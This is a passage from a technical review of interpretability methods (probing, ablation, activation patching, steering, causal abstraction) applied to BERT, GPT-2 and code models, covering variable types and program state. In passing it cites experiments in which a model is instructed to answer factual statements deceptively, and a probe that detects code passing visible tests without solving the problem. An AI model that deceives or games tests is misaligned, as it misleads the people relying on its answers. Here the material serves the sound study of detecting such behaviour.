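| Broad parts of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
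| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could find the start of a phrase with 85.1 per cent accuracy, against 59 per cent for always guessing the more common label. Yet removing this information did no harm. Grammatical relations had the lowest probe accuracy, and removing them did the most damage. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage. Six properties are too few to estimate a correlation, but the result for phrase starts is enough to show that a probe can decode a property at a point where the model doesn't need it.

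The row for grammatical relations is weak evidence that BERT uses them. INLP removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing the same number of random dimensions did almost as much harm. The evidence for broad parts of speech is stronger, because removing them lowered accuracy by 32 points, while removing random dimensions lowered it by only about 4.

The errors also fit the property removed, as Harding's criterion of use requires. Elazar and colleagues hid words and made BERT guess them from context. Removing information about broad parts of speech lowered its accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82 to 17 per cent, but on nouns only from 43 to 34. In some sentences, BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final".

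The result for phrase boundaries depends on the setting. With the words hidden, removing information about the starts and ends of phrases lowered the score by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for removing random directions. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may also use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer depend on them by the last layer.

INLP is imprecise. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) reports that in two of three cases, removing random directions did more damage than INLP. This didn't happen with LEACE or with mean projection, which removes the differences between class averages.

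### Removing all of the property and little else

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, proposed two measures to address these worries. Completeness measures how fully an intervention removes or changes the target property, and selectivity measures how well it leaves other properties alone. Hewitt and Liang use "selectivity" for a different measure, based on control tasks, so "intervention selectivity" is a safer name here.

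Their test sentences were like "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where BERT has to choose between "lock" and "locks". The target was the number of the subject, "boy", and the property to preserve was the number of the nearest noun, "keys". They measured both with separate validation probes, trained on sentences in which the two numbers were independent. For the removal of a property with $k$ values, completeness is

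$$C = 1 - \frac{k}{k-1}\, d(p, u)$$

where $p$ gives the probe's probabilities after the intervention, $u$ is an even split, and $d$ is half the sum of the absolute differences. Intervention selectivity is

$$S = 1 - \frac{d(p_{\text{after}}, p_{\text{before}})}{m}$$

where the probabilities now concern the other property and $m$ is the largest shift possible. If the first probe still gives "singular" a probability of 0.8, then $d = 0.3$ and $C = 0.4$. If the second probe's probability for "plural" drops from 0.9 to 0.7, then $d = 0.2$, $m = 0.9$ and $S \approx 0.78$.

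In BERT's last layer, INLP scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for intervention selectivity. AlterRep finds its directions in the same way but pushes the activation to the opposite side, from singular to plural. It scored 1.00 for completeness and 0.72 for selectivity. Three methods that used nonlinear probes to change grammatical number scored between 0.73 and 0.89 for completeness but below 0.40 for selectivity. In layers 1 to 9, however, these nonlinear methods balanced completeness and selectivity best.

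Canby and colleagues suggest that INLP's low completeness may be partly an artefact. An English noun is either singular or plural, so an activation with number removed matches no real input, and a validation probe may respond to it unpredictably. This is a reason to prefer changing a property to deleting it. High intervention selectivity shows only that the intervention left the checked properties largely intact, and here only one was checked. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same measures to Llama-3-8B and Pythia-70M and reports that a newer method achieves perfect completeness on a set of grammar tasks.

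### Ablating the features behind a truth probe

A probe's direction may combine features that the model uses with features that it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two for a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They told the model to respond deceptively to factual statements with "True" or "False", and used an SAE with 16,384 features at layer 20.

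They ranked the features in two ways. The first ranking used $|w \cdot d_i|$, the alignment between the probe's weights $w$ and the feature's direction $d_i$. The second used the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False" with respect to each feature's strength. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though chance would give fewer than one. To ablate a set of features, they subtracted each feature's direction multiplied by its strength.

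Ablating 16 features that ranked high in both the probe and gradient rankings flipped 13 per cent of the answers. Ablating 16 that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 per cent, and ablating random features flipped 1 per cent. Over five repetitions with 23 features per set, the gap was narrower, with 10.5 per cent flipped for the shared features and 5.9 per cent for the probe-only features. The comparison also favours the shared features, because the gradient ranking had selected them for their estimated influence on the same output that the experiment measured.

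A further comparison, with 16 features per set and five repetitions, helps to judge how much this matters:

| Features ablated | Answers flipped (%) | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score | 17.6 | 0.40 |
| High on both lists | 12.1 | 0.05 |
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1 | 0.16 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4 | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8 | 0.00 |

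The features with the highest gradients did no better than those best aligned with the probe, so selecting by gradient cannot alone explain the shared set's lead. The set in the first row did best, and Tiwari and colleagues chose it without using the gradient. They trained a mask that takes into account both a feature's alignment with the probe and its strength on real inputs. The probe therefore helps to find features that the model uses, but its weights alone do not identify them well. Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1 per cent of the answers.

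In one run with the shared features, 86 of the 90 answers that flipped went from "True" to "False". These features push the model towards answering "True", which is different from representing that a statement is true.

### Activation patching and steering

Ablation often produces activations that no input would cause, whereas activation patching takes the replacement activation from a real input. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a model that continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The researcher stores an activation from that run, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the stored activation in place of the original. If the model now answers "Paris", the patched part carries something that determines the city.

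What a patch transfers depends on how the two inputs differ. The reordered programs from the test of the string cluster are good inputs for studying types because they contain the same symbols, but `x` is an integer in one and a string in the other. If a patch at `x` makes the model continue with a string operation, it may have transferred either the type or the value `"41"` with its quotation marks. Patching from a program where `x` holds a different string, built without quotation marks, would help to distinguish the two.

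One can also patch a single direction. If $h_A$ is the stored activation and $h_B$ the one in the current run, then

$$h_B' = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v$$

gives the current run the other input's value along $v$ and leaves the rest as it was.

Steering needs no second input. The researcher adds a multiple of a steering vector, $h' = h + \beta v$, which shifts every activation by the same amount. Studies of variable types and of truth use this method. If steering towards "string" makes the model write string operations, the later layers can respond to that direction. This doesn't show that the direction normally varies with the type, or that the model relies on it without steering. A large enough push in many other directions may also change the output, so a fair test compares the steering vector with random vectors of the same length.

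Probing and patching gave different results in *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026), an experiment on rhyme. Models completed couplets with first lines such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright". Linear probes at the line break could predict the second line's rhyme word before the model began writing that line. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, these probes predicted it clearly better than probes at the next token.

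Ma and Rui then replaced the residual stream at the line break with the one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the best layer made 63 per cent of the second lines end with the other couplet's rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the rate was near zero at every layer, even though the probes had detected the rhyme there. In these two models, patching worked at the last word of the first line instead. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, with 20 samples each, so the 63 per cent figure is imprecise (the 95 per cent interval runs from 48 to 78). The difference between the models is still far larger than that uncertainty.

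### A patch that opens a dormant pathway

Patching a direction can change the output in the expected way even when the model doesn't normally use that direction. Makelov and colleagues show this with a network that copies its input $x$. Its three hidden units have activations $(x, 0, x)$ and output weights $(0, 2, 1)$. The third unit does all the copying, since the first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0.

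Now let the current input be 1 and the other input 5, and patch along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The hidden activations change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The patch produces this output by using the variation in the first unit to switch on the second, while the third unit still holds the old value. A patch can therefore seem to have found where the network stores its input when it has not.

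Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The model had to finish sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and John then gives some milk to somebody. The right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for a direction that encodes which of the two names comes first. DAS learns a direction by making patching along it as effective as possible. They searched the MLP at layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little to this task.

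Patching the learned direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7 per cent, whereas patching the whole MLP increased it by 8 per cent. Much of the learned direction lay in dimensions that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero. Patching only the part outside those dimensions reduced the preference by 13.5 per cent.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as facts about the network's geometry. They point out that the third unit of the small network, which actually does the copying, fails the same test. The readable part of its direction is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and patching along that part moves the output only from 1 to 1.8.

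This calculation depends on leaving the readable part at its reduced length of about 0.45. If it is rescaled to length 1, the patch gives the full output of 5. The misleading direction then gives the same output, because the output depends on only one combination of the three units and both directions have the same readable part. With or without rescaling, the test cannot distinguish the good direction from the misleading one in this network. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in the small example, since a rotation of the hidden units swaps the two roles.

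The dispute about GPT-2 therefore matters more, and is partly about what counts as an effect. The patch made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a null result. They add that if the correct name's probability fell from 0.505 to 0.5025, this would count as a reduction of about 50 per cent in the model's preference for that name, without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a signal, so one that shifts the preference by half is important even if it rarely changes the answer alone.

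Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain why a part can have a larger effect than the whole. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of parts at right angles to each other add up to the effect of the whole. By this result, the rest of the MLP in the GPT-2 case must have had an opposing effect of roughly 55 points. A method that searches for the direction with the largest effect will tend to leave out whatever opposes it.

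Tanyel and Ayvaz's experiments support this account. In a film-review task with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction learned by DAS just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole activation did. When they changed only the training goal, from producing a larger effect to matching the network's own effect, most of the excess disappeared. So Wu and colleagues are right that the learned direction is real, but its effect doesn't measure how much the model normally uses it. Anyone who reports such an effect should also report the effect of patching the whole activation at the same place.

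### Causal abstraction and flexible mappings

Causal abstraction extends patching from testing a single signal to testing a hypothesis about the algorithm a network carries out. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops the general theory. For the `print(x)` programs, the hypothesis might be that the model first determines the type of `x` and then chooses an operation that this type allows.

To test whether the network implements the algorithm, the researcher matches the algorithm's variable "type" with a part of the network's activations. The researcher then takes two programs and runs the algorithm on the first, but replaces the value of "type" with its value from the second. The researcher makes the same change in the network by patching the matching activations from the second program into the run on the first. If the algorithm and the network then give the same answer for 95 of 100 pairs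 of programs, the interchange intervention accuracy is 95 per cent.

The matching part can be a coordinate of the transformed activation rather than a neuron. An alignment map $\phi$ rewrites the activation in new coordinates, the researcher exchanges some of these coordinates, and the inverse $\phi^{-1}$ turns the result back into an activation. DAS allows only rotations, so each new coordinate corresponds to a direction, but the general definition of causal abstraction also allows nonlinear maps.

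Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the test is uninformative without a limit on $\phi$, because under fairly mild assumptions some map perfectly aligns any algorithm for a task with any network that solves it. The main assumptions are that different inputs always give different activations and that each layer has some activation for every possible output. The new coordinates can then record which inputs they came from, and $\phi^{-1}$ can turn each mixture of coordinates into an activation that produces the answer the algorithm requires. The argument resembles Pimentel and colleagues' argument about probes, which also relies on activations that preserve the whole input.

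The problem also arises in practice, even when the theorem's assumptions don't hold. Pythia models with random weights could not do a task like the one with Mary and John, yet Sutter and colleagues reached 100 per cent interchange accuracy on them with a flexible nonlinear map. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the flexible map's accuracy was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. A linear map's accuracy followed the model's progress more closely.

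The flexible map failed when the test sentences contained names that were absent from its training data, so testing on new names, and on networks with random weights, would have exposed it. Restricting the map to linear functions also helps, and may rule out few real variables in language models. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* says that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a large pretrained language model. However, *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that even some linear maps, more flexible than rotations, can connect unrelated features, for example by making the gender of a subject control whether the verb is singular or plural.

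### When ablation changes nothing

If removing a signal leaves the output unchanged, the model may not use the signal, or it may have another copy. Suppose two directions both have the value 1 for an integer and 0 for a string, and the later layers use whichever value is larger. Removing either direction leaves the other at 1, so nothing changes. Removing both makes every integer look like a string to the later layers. Someone who tested the directions one at a time would wrongly conclude that the model uses neither.

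Ma and Rui ran into this problem in Gemma-3-27B when they looked for the attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer, that carry information about the rhyme to the line break. Patching any single head had no measurable effect, and patching the three that attended most strongly to the rhyme word had almost none. Patching the top five together changed the rhyme in 46 per cent of the samples.

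A network may also compensate for an ablation. Elazar and colleagues removed information about broad parts of speech from each of BERT's first seven layers in turn, and probes on later layers recovered most of it when the words were visible. Makelov and colleagues mention earlier work on backup components, which are normally inactive but take over when another component fails.

Ablating SAE features can miss most of the signal a probe detects. Tiwari and colleagues tried their method on a probe for code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem. Only 26 per cent of the probe's margin remained when the SAE reconstructed the activations, so ablating SAE features hardly changed the probe's predictions on the original activations.

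A null result is more informative when the experiment also shows where the model gets the information instead. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the line break had no effect on the rhyme, but patching the last word of the first line changed it, even in late layers, when the line break already contained the original rhyme. The two positions then held conflicting rhymes, and the models mostly followed the one at the last word. If they had relied on both, patching the line break should also have had some effect. It is therefore fairly likely that these models don't use the rhyme at the line break, which the null result alone could not have shown.

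## Types in code models

A variable's type determines which operations make sense for it. For example, Python can add 1 to an integer but not to a string. A code model therefore writes the next line of a program better if it gets the types right. Probing experiments have decoded types from the activations of code models, and steering experiments have corrected wrong type predictions. These two kinds of experiment measure different things, and neither has yet shown that a model uses the type signal that a probe finds.

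### Names and use

Java programmers normally declare the type of every variable. In Python and TypeScript, they can add type annotations to some variables and leave others without. A type checker then looks for contradictions without running the program. Type prediction is the task of filling in a missing annotation, and Lucchetti and Guha (2025), in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, give this example, where the question mark stands for the annotation:

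```python
def is_palindrome(s: ?):
    s = s.lower()
    return s[::-1] == s
```

The method `lower()` exists for strings but not for integers or lists, so the variable's type is `str`. It would still be `str` if the programmer had named the variable `n`. A model that guessed from that name would probably give the wrong answer, "integer", because `n` is an integer in most programs.

How a variable is used doesn't always determine its type. A function that returns `x + x` works for integers, strings and lists, so the variable's name may be the best evidence of its type. A programmer can also annotate any variable as `Any`, which the type checker accepts but which gives no information about the type.

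When the code does determine a variable's type, the variable's name seems to matter little. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) removed annotations and comments that gave the type away, then asked models for the type of a variable under its original name, a meaningless name, or a name that suggested a different type. The only statistically clear difference was that GPT-4o-mini did 5.4 points better with misleading names than with meaningless ones, the opposite of what reliance on names would predict. The experiment tested the models' answers, not their internal representations.

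### Decoding types in Java and Python

Gorgone and Carcassi (2026), in *TypeProbe*, trained linear probes on two code models, SantaCoder with 1.1 billion parameters and CodeLlama with 7 billion. They generated 90,000 programs in each of three forms: Java, Python with type annotations, and Python without them (untyped Python). The three sets implement the same programs, but the researchers drew the names and values at random for each set, so matching programs never share them. One of the simplest untyped Python programs looks like this:

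```python
def f_a(x):
    return x + 1

def f_b(xs):
    return len(xs)

n = 30328
y = f_?(n)
```

The model has to complete the function's name. Here `f_a` needs a number and `f_b` needs something with a length, such as a list. Since `n` is an integer, the answer is `f_a`. Gorgone and Carcassi recorded the activation at the last token before the model's answer, when it has already processed the code on both sides of the gap. For every layer, they trained probes on three tasks:

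- **Function:** which of the two functions the program calls (`f_a`).
- **Argument type:** the type of `n` (integer).
- **Result type:** the type of `y` (also integer, because `f_a` returns one).

The last two tasks have eight possible answers, namely strings, Booleans (true or false), integers, floats (numbers with a decimal point), and lists of each.

The control task gave every example its own random label, so control accuracy stayed at about chance. Selectivity in this study is therefore just accuracy minus chance, with a maximum of 87.5 for types and 50 for functions.

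The table gives the selectivity for argument types, both with random names and with misleading ones:

| Model | Probe trained on | Probe tested on | Random names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | untyped Python | untyped Python | 85 | 76 |
| SantaCoder | untyped Python | Java | 73 | 53 |
| SantaCoder | Java | untyped Python | 64 | 53 |
| CodeLlama | untyped Python | untyped Python | 84 | 61 |
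| CodeLlama | untyped Python | Java | 47 | 28 |
| CodeLlama | Java | untyped Python | 73 | 39 |

A probe trained on untyped Python cannot have learned to detect words such as `int` and `String`, so its transfer to Java is especially informative. Its selectivity on Java was 73 for SantaCoder and 47 for CodeLlama, or about 86 and 60 per cent accuracy, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. Both models therefore represent argument types in partly similar ways in the two languages.

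But randomising names and values doesn't remove every surface cue. In the example, the digits in `n = 30328` show that the value is an integer. In both languages, a string has quotation marks and a float has a decimal point. A probe could do well on argument types by detecting how the program writes the value, and much of this would carry over from Python to Java. Lists are harder to explain this way, since a list is `["a", "b"]` in Python and `Arrays.asList("a", "b")` in Java, and SantaCoder's probes still separated most list types after transfer. But the strings inside the list have quotation marks in both languages. Programs with lines like `n = len("whale")` would be a better test, as would the same probes on a network with random weights.

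To make names misleading, Gorgone and Carcassi named every variable after a type it didn't have, so an integer might be called `var_float`, and named functions after types they didn't return. This lowered selectivity in every row of the table, even when the code had explicit type annotations. Selectivity fell from 77 to 36 for a CodeLlama probe trained on Java and tested on annotated Python.

The errors suggest that the probes weren't relying only on the names. The researchers chose each misleading type at random from the seven wrong ones, so a probe that followed the names would have spread its errors evenly over all seven. But on untyped Python, SantaCoder's probe often mistook integers for floats, CodeLlama's mistook floats for integers, and both confused different kinds of list. Predictions for strings were fairly stable. Misleading names seem to make similar types harder to tell apart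 more than they replace the true type with the one in the name.

The result-type task was meant to test something harder, whether the activations contain the outcome of applying the right function to `n`. These are the selectivities with random names:

| Probe trained on | Probe tested on | SantaCoder | CodeLlama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | Java | 83 | 91 |
| Java | annotated Python | 70 | 45 |
| Java | untyped Python | 15 | 4 |
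| untyped Python | untyped Python | 40 | 44 |
| untyped Python | Java | 53 | 45 |

(The 91 is above the stated maximum, which is possible only if the control probe did somewhat worse than chance.)

CodeLlama's score may have dropped from 91 to 4 because Java programs declare the type of the result, as in `int y = f_?(n)`. A probe trained on Java can score well by detecting that declaration, which untyped Python lacks. Probes trained on untyped Python did at least as well on Java as on Python. The directions they learned without declarations therefore also respond to declared types, which is better evidence of a shared representation than the high scores within Java.

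It is less clear that the models work out the result in untyped Python. Selectivities of 40 and 44 correspond to accuracies of 52.5 and 56.5 per cent. Each program has only two functions, so a probe that could read both return types but had to guess which function the program calls would be right whenever the two types match and half the time otherwise. If they match in one program out of eight, its accuracy would be about 56 per cent. The function task supports this explanation. In untyped Python, selectivity on that task was only 4 out of 50 for SantaCoder and 12 for CodeLlama, even though the same activations revealed the argument's type almost perfectly.

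The best layers for all three tasks were near the middle of both networks. Gorgone and Carcassi did not intervene on the activations, and they acknowledge that their probes cannot show whether the models use this information when writing code.

### One vector that repairs many types

Lucchetti and Guha intervened, starting with real Python and TypeScript programs in which a model correctly predicted a missing type annotation. They then made random edits that didn't change the program's behaviour: renaming variables, removing other annotations, renaming programmer-defined types, or giving built-in types new names. After each edit they had the model predict the type again, and they stopped when it got the type wrong.

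In one Python program, a parameter called `config` had the type `dict`, a dictionary. When it was renamed `__tmp0` throughout, the model predicted `Repository`, an invented type. This left unclear whether the model had lost the type information or had failed to use it.

To find out, they collected hundreds of pairs, each with an original program $p_i^+$ and its edited version $p_i^-$, and averaged the difference between their activations at layer $\ell$:

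$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[h_\ell(p_i^+) - h_\ell(p_i^-)\big]$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the activation at the last token before the model predicts the type. They added this vector to the activations for other edited programs, usually at five neighbouring layers. For each of five models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, the test set consisted of 100 programs that the model got wrong, so the accuracy without steering was zero.

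In TypeScript, steering in the later middle layers corrected 50 to 60 per cent of the predictions when the researchers had used all kinds of edit, and up to 80 per cent when they had only renamed types. With 100 programs, each figure is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. The vector worked about as well on new programs as on those used to compute it. Steering nearly always helped more than putting two worked examples in the prompt.

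Random vectors did much worse, but they still repaired some predictions. This is to be expected, because the researchers stopped editing at the first mistake, so in many of the test programs the model was probably close to the right answer and a small push in almost any direction might tip it back. In an earlier version of the paper, Lucchetti and Guha (2024) gave exact figures for two StarCoderBase models on larger test sets. These are the percentages repaired in the smaller model, which has 1 billion parameters:

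| Edit | Python, steering | Python, random | TypeScript, steering | TypeScript, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed types | 90 | 10 | 75 | 11 |
| Removed annotations | 48 | 20 | 41 | 31 |
| Renamed variables | 24 | 17 | 29 | 26 |
| All edits | 36 | 16 | 51 | 11 |

Steering had the least effect on renamed variables, the edit most relevant to the difference between names and use. In TypeScript it hardly did better than a random vector, though the gap was wider in the 7-billion-parameter model, at 26 against 9 per cent. This may be because the way some of these variables are used doesn't fully determine their type. If a function only passes `config` on to another function, the name was good evidence of the type, and renaming the variable removed that evidence.

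A related result in the final version supports this. Steering helped less for the combinations of model and edit where more of the "wrong" answers still passed the type checker (correlation −0.69). Many of those answers were correct but vague, such as `any`, or `dict` where the programmer had written `Config`, and the vector did not make them more precise.

Vectors also worked across languages. In the final version, a vector from TypeScript was nearly as good on Python programs as one from Python, and vice versa. The earlier figures for the small model are more mixed. With renamed types, the TypeScript vector repaired 85 per cent of the Python predictions and the Python vector 90 per cent. With all edits, they repaired 27 and 36 per cent. On TypeScript programs with all edits, the Python vector repaired 34 per cent and the TypeScript vector 51 per cent.

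The researchers added the same vector to every program, although the right answer was a string in one, a dictionary in another and a programmer's own class in a third. No type was the answer in more than four of the 100 test programs, so a vector that meant "string" could have repaired at most four. Repairing 50 programs requires getting at least 13 different types right, so the result does not show that the researchers had found the models' representation of types.

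Averaging the differences between original and edited programs to compute the vector also tends to remove information about particular types. Both programs in a pair have the same correct type, so if the model represents that type in both, it cancels in the subtraction. If an edit instead made the model represent a float as an integer, the difference would contain "float minus integer", but another pair might contain "integer minus float", and most of this would average out over hundreds of varied pairs.

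So the information about the correct type must come from the program's own activations, and the vector must help the later layers use it. Suppose those layers score each type by multiplying the evidence for it by a number $g$, and answer with a made-up class unless some score is above 1. The evidence for "string" is 2 in one program, and the evidence for "float" is 2 in another. With $g = 1$, both answers are right. If odd variable names lower $g$ to 0.3, both scores drop to 0.6 and both answers are wrong. A vector that adds 0.7 to $g$ corrects both answers without containing any information about strings or floats.

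Lucchetti and Guha interpret their results similarly, as evidence of a type-prediction mechanism that the two languages share and that sometimes fails to activate. I would put more emphasis on the possibility that the vector only cancels the effect of strange names.

The edited programs in both languages contain the same kind of arbitrary names, so the transfer between Python and TypeScript fits this explanation too. It would be useful to compare the original vector with one computed from edits that did not cause a mistake. If that vector repaired as many predictions, the original would have more to do with undoing edits than with types. Under either explanation, much of the information about the correct type survived the edit.

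### Neurons for programming languages

If models share a mechanism for types across languages, they might have neurons that serve several languages. Two studies looked for such neurons and for neurons that serve only one language.

Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, selected neurons that were active mostly on one or two of 12 languages (11 programming languages and English). They set these neurons to zero and measured how much worse the model predicted text in each language. In Llama 3.1 8B, zeroing the neurons selected for a language mostly harmed that language, but the effect was much less specific for Java and C#. In CodeLlama 7B, only English had neurons whose removal clearly harmed it more than the other languages, which suggests that the programming languages share most of their neurons.

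Activity alone can be a poor guide, however. Yin, Gu and Shen (2026), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, tried the same selection method on Llama 3.1 8B, and removing the "Python" neurons lowered the share of Python problems solved only from 46.3 to 42.8 per cent. They replaced it with a score that multiplies the size of a neuron's activation by the size of the loss gradient with respect to it. A neuron counted as specific to a language if its score there was at least 1.5 times its score in any other. The table gives the percentage of programming problems that the model solved within three attempts:

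| Neurons set to zero | Number | Python | Go | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 46.3 | 34.8 | 40.9 |
| Python-specific | 4,656 | 7.9 | 26.8 | 9.2 |
| Random | 4,656 | 37.8 | 31.1 | 37.2 |
| Go-specific | 315 | 44.5 | 4.3 | 43.9 |
| Random | 315 | 48.2 | 32.9 | 42.7 |
| Shared by all languages | 12,087 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random | 12,087 | 21.3 | 8.0 | 12.4 |

Removing 315 of the Go neurons nearly ended the model's ability to write Go but left Python and JavaScript almost intact. The "Python" neurons are less specific, because removing them damaged JavaScript almost as much as Python. In the larger Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, however, removing the Python neurons hardly affected JavaScript.

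Neither study provides direct evidence about types, because neither varied a variable's type while keeping the language the same. A neuron the model needs to write Go might handle the keyword `func` or the layout of a loop. Yin and colleagues interpret the shared neurons as encoding universal programming constructs, but a model that solves no problems in any language may have lost the ability to write coherent text. *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control* (Rahman, Guha and Menon, 2026) steers models towards a particular programming language or library, which again concerns language identity.

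Yin and colleagues also found that in some middle layers, a program's average activation changed little when they renamed its variables or replaced the program with a solution to the same problem in another language. This fits the probing results of Gorgone and Carcassi, who could also decode types best in the middle layers. But two solutions to the same problem share much more than their types, and an average over all tokens cannot distinguish one variable's type from another's.

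In 2025, Marc North and colleagues found that the same attention heads convey information about variable types in three programming languages, according to *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (Vasson, Ognev and colleagues, 2026).

### Patching one type for another

Vasson and colleagues also combined probes with interventions, but they studied variables' roles rather than their types. One such role is to hold the best value found so far, as `best` does in `if x < best: best = x`. They paired programs with edited versions in which the variable no longer had its role. Their probes ranked 81 to 88 per cent of the pairs correctly, compared with 75 per cent for a baseline that used only the characters of the code.

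They then removed SAE features associated with the roles from three Gemma models and had the models write programs. The role disappeared in 244 of 387 cases, but only 21 of those programs passed their tests. Removing random features produced programs that changed the role and passed their tests about as often. An experiment on types should therefore check that the new code is correct for the new type, not just that it changed.

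An easy first step would be to apply a type probe to Lucchetti and Guha's edited programs before and after steering. If the probe predicted the wrong type before steering and the right one after, the steering vector would be restoring the type signal. If the probe predicted the right type both times, the vector would be helping later layers use a signal that was already there.

Activation patching could then test whether the model uses the signal. Take these two programs, where annotations make it clear what each function accepts:

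```python
def f_a(x: int):
    return x + 1

def f_b(x: list):
    return len(x)

n = 30328
y = f_?(n)
```

```python
def f_a(x: list):
    return len(x)

def f_b(x: int):
    return x + 1

n = [5, 8]
y = f_?(n)
```

The right answer is `f_a` in both programs. The test is to run the model on the program with the integer while replacing the part of the activation that the type probe reads with the corresponding part from the program with the list. If this part carries the type and the model uses it, the answer should change to `f_b`, which accepts a list in the program with the integer. If the patch only carried over the other program's answer, the answer would still be `f_a`.

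The researcher has to patch at a layer where the type is decodable but the model has not yet chosen a function. As controls, patching from a program where `n` is a different integer, or patching along random directions, should leave the answer at `f_a`. Replacing `[5, 8]` with `sorted({5, 8})`, which produces the same list without square brackets, would test whether the patch carries the type or just the punctuation. If patching the type doesn't change the answer, the researcher should also patch the whole activation and other token positions, since later layers might get the type of `n` from somewhere else.

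The researcher could also let the patched model continue writing code. A model that treats `n` as a list might write `for item in n:`, which fails for an integer. Running the new code with a real list in place of `n` would show whether it is correct for lists. The researcher could try the same kind of patch on the model's own mistakes. If a misleading name makes both the probe and the model treat an integer as a list, patching in "integer" should make the model write code that runs.

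## Program state in models trained on code

A variable's type often stays the same throughout a program while its value changes from line to line. The program state is the set of variables that exist at a given point in the run, together with their values. Take this program:

```python
a = 3
b = a + 4
a = b * 2
```

| After line | `a` | `b` | Is `a` even? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | not yet defined | no |
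| 2 | 3 | 7 | no |
| 3 | 14 | 7 | yes |

The columns for `a` and `b` give the full state. The last column gives an abstract state, which keeps only some of the full state's properties. An abstract state can sometimes be updated without knowing the full one. Line 3 makes `a` even for any whole number `b`, so a probe that decodes "even" doesn't show that the model has computed 14.

### A robot on a grid

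*Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) tested whether a model can learn to track program state from text that never shows the intermediate states. It used a reduced version of Karel, a teaching language in which programs move a robot around an 8-by-8 grid with obstacles and markers. The reduced version has five operations (`move`, `turnLeft`, `turnRight`, `putMarker` and `pickMarker`) and no variables, loops or conditions.

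The researchers generated 500,000 random programs of 6 to 10 operations and ran each on five random grids. Each training text contained the five starting grids with their final grids, followed by the program. A transformer with 350 million parameters learned to predict the next token in these texts. By the end of training, it wrote a correct program for 92.4 per cent of 10,000 new sets of grids.

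While the model generated programs, Jin and Rinard recorded the activation used to generate each operation, averaged over all layers. They trained probes to predict three properties of the state that the operation would produce: the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether it faced an obstacle. This abstract state leaves out the markers and most of the grid. The geometric mean of the three accuracies was 63.2 per cent for a linear probe and 82.3 per cent for a probe with two hidden layers.

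Probe scores were measured after roughly every 5 per cent of training. In the first half, the model wrote repetitive programs, and only about 10 per cent were correct. At one point it responded to every task with nine `pickMarker` operations. Probe scores from this period mean little, because a probe has few different states to learn when the programs are alike. In the third quarter, the programs became more varied, the share of correct ones rose to 25 per cent, and probe scores reached their lowest point. In the last quarter, the share of correct programs rose above 90 per cent, and probe scores rose with it.

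Over the second half of training, the share of correct programs accounted for 90 per cent of the variance in the linear probe's score. This is weaker evidence of a connection than it sounds, because it rests on only about ten snapshots and almost any two quantities that rise during training will be strongly correlated.

The model can't simply have memorised the states. All the training programs had at least six operations, so the training texts never included the result of a shorter one. Yet the probe with two hidden layers identified the robot's direction 87 per cent of the time after five operations, about as often as after six. Its accuracy on position fell from 93 per cent after one operation to 63 per cent after eight, as one would expect if small errors add up while the model follows the program.

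Jin and Rinard also trained probes to predict states that lay further ahead. They compared them with a baseline that takes the true current state and assumes that nothing will change:

| | Current state | One operation later | Two operations later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 63.2 | 61.1 | 60.1 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 79.2 | 77.3 |
| Copying the true current state | 100.0 | 83.9 | 75.6 |

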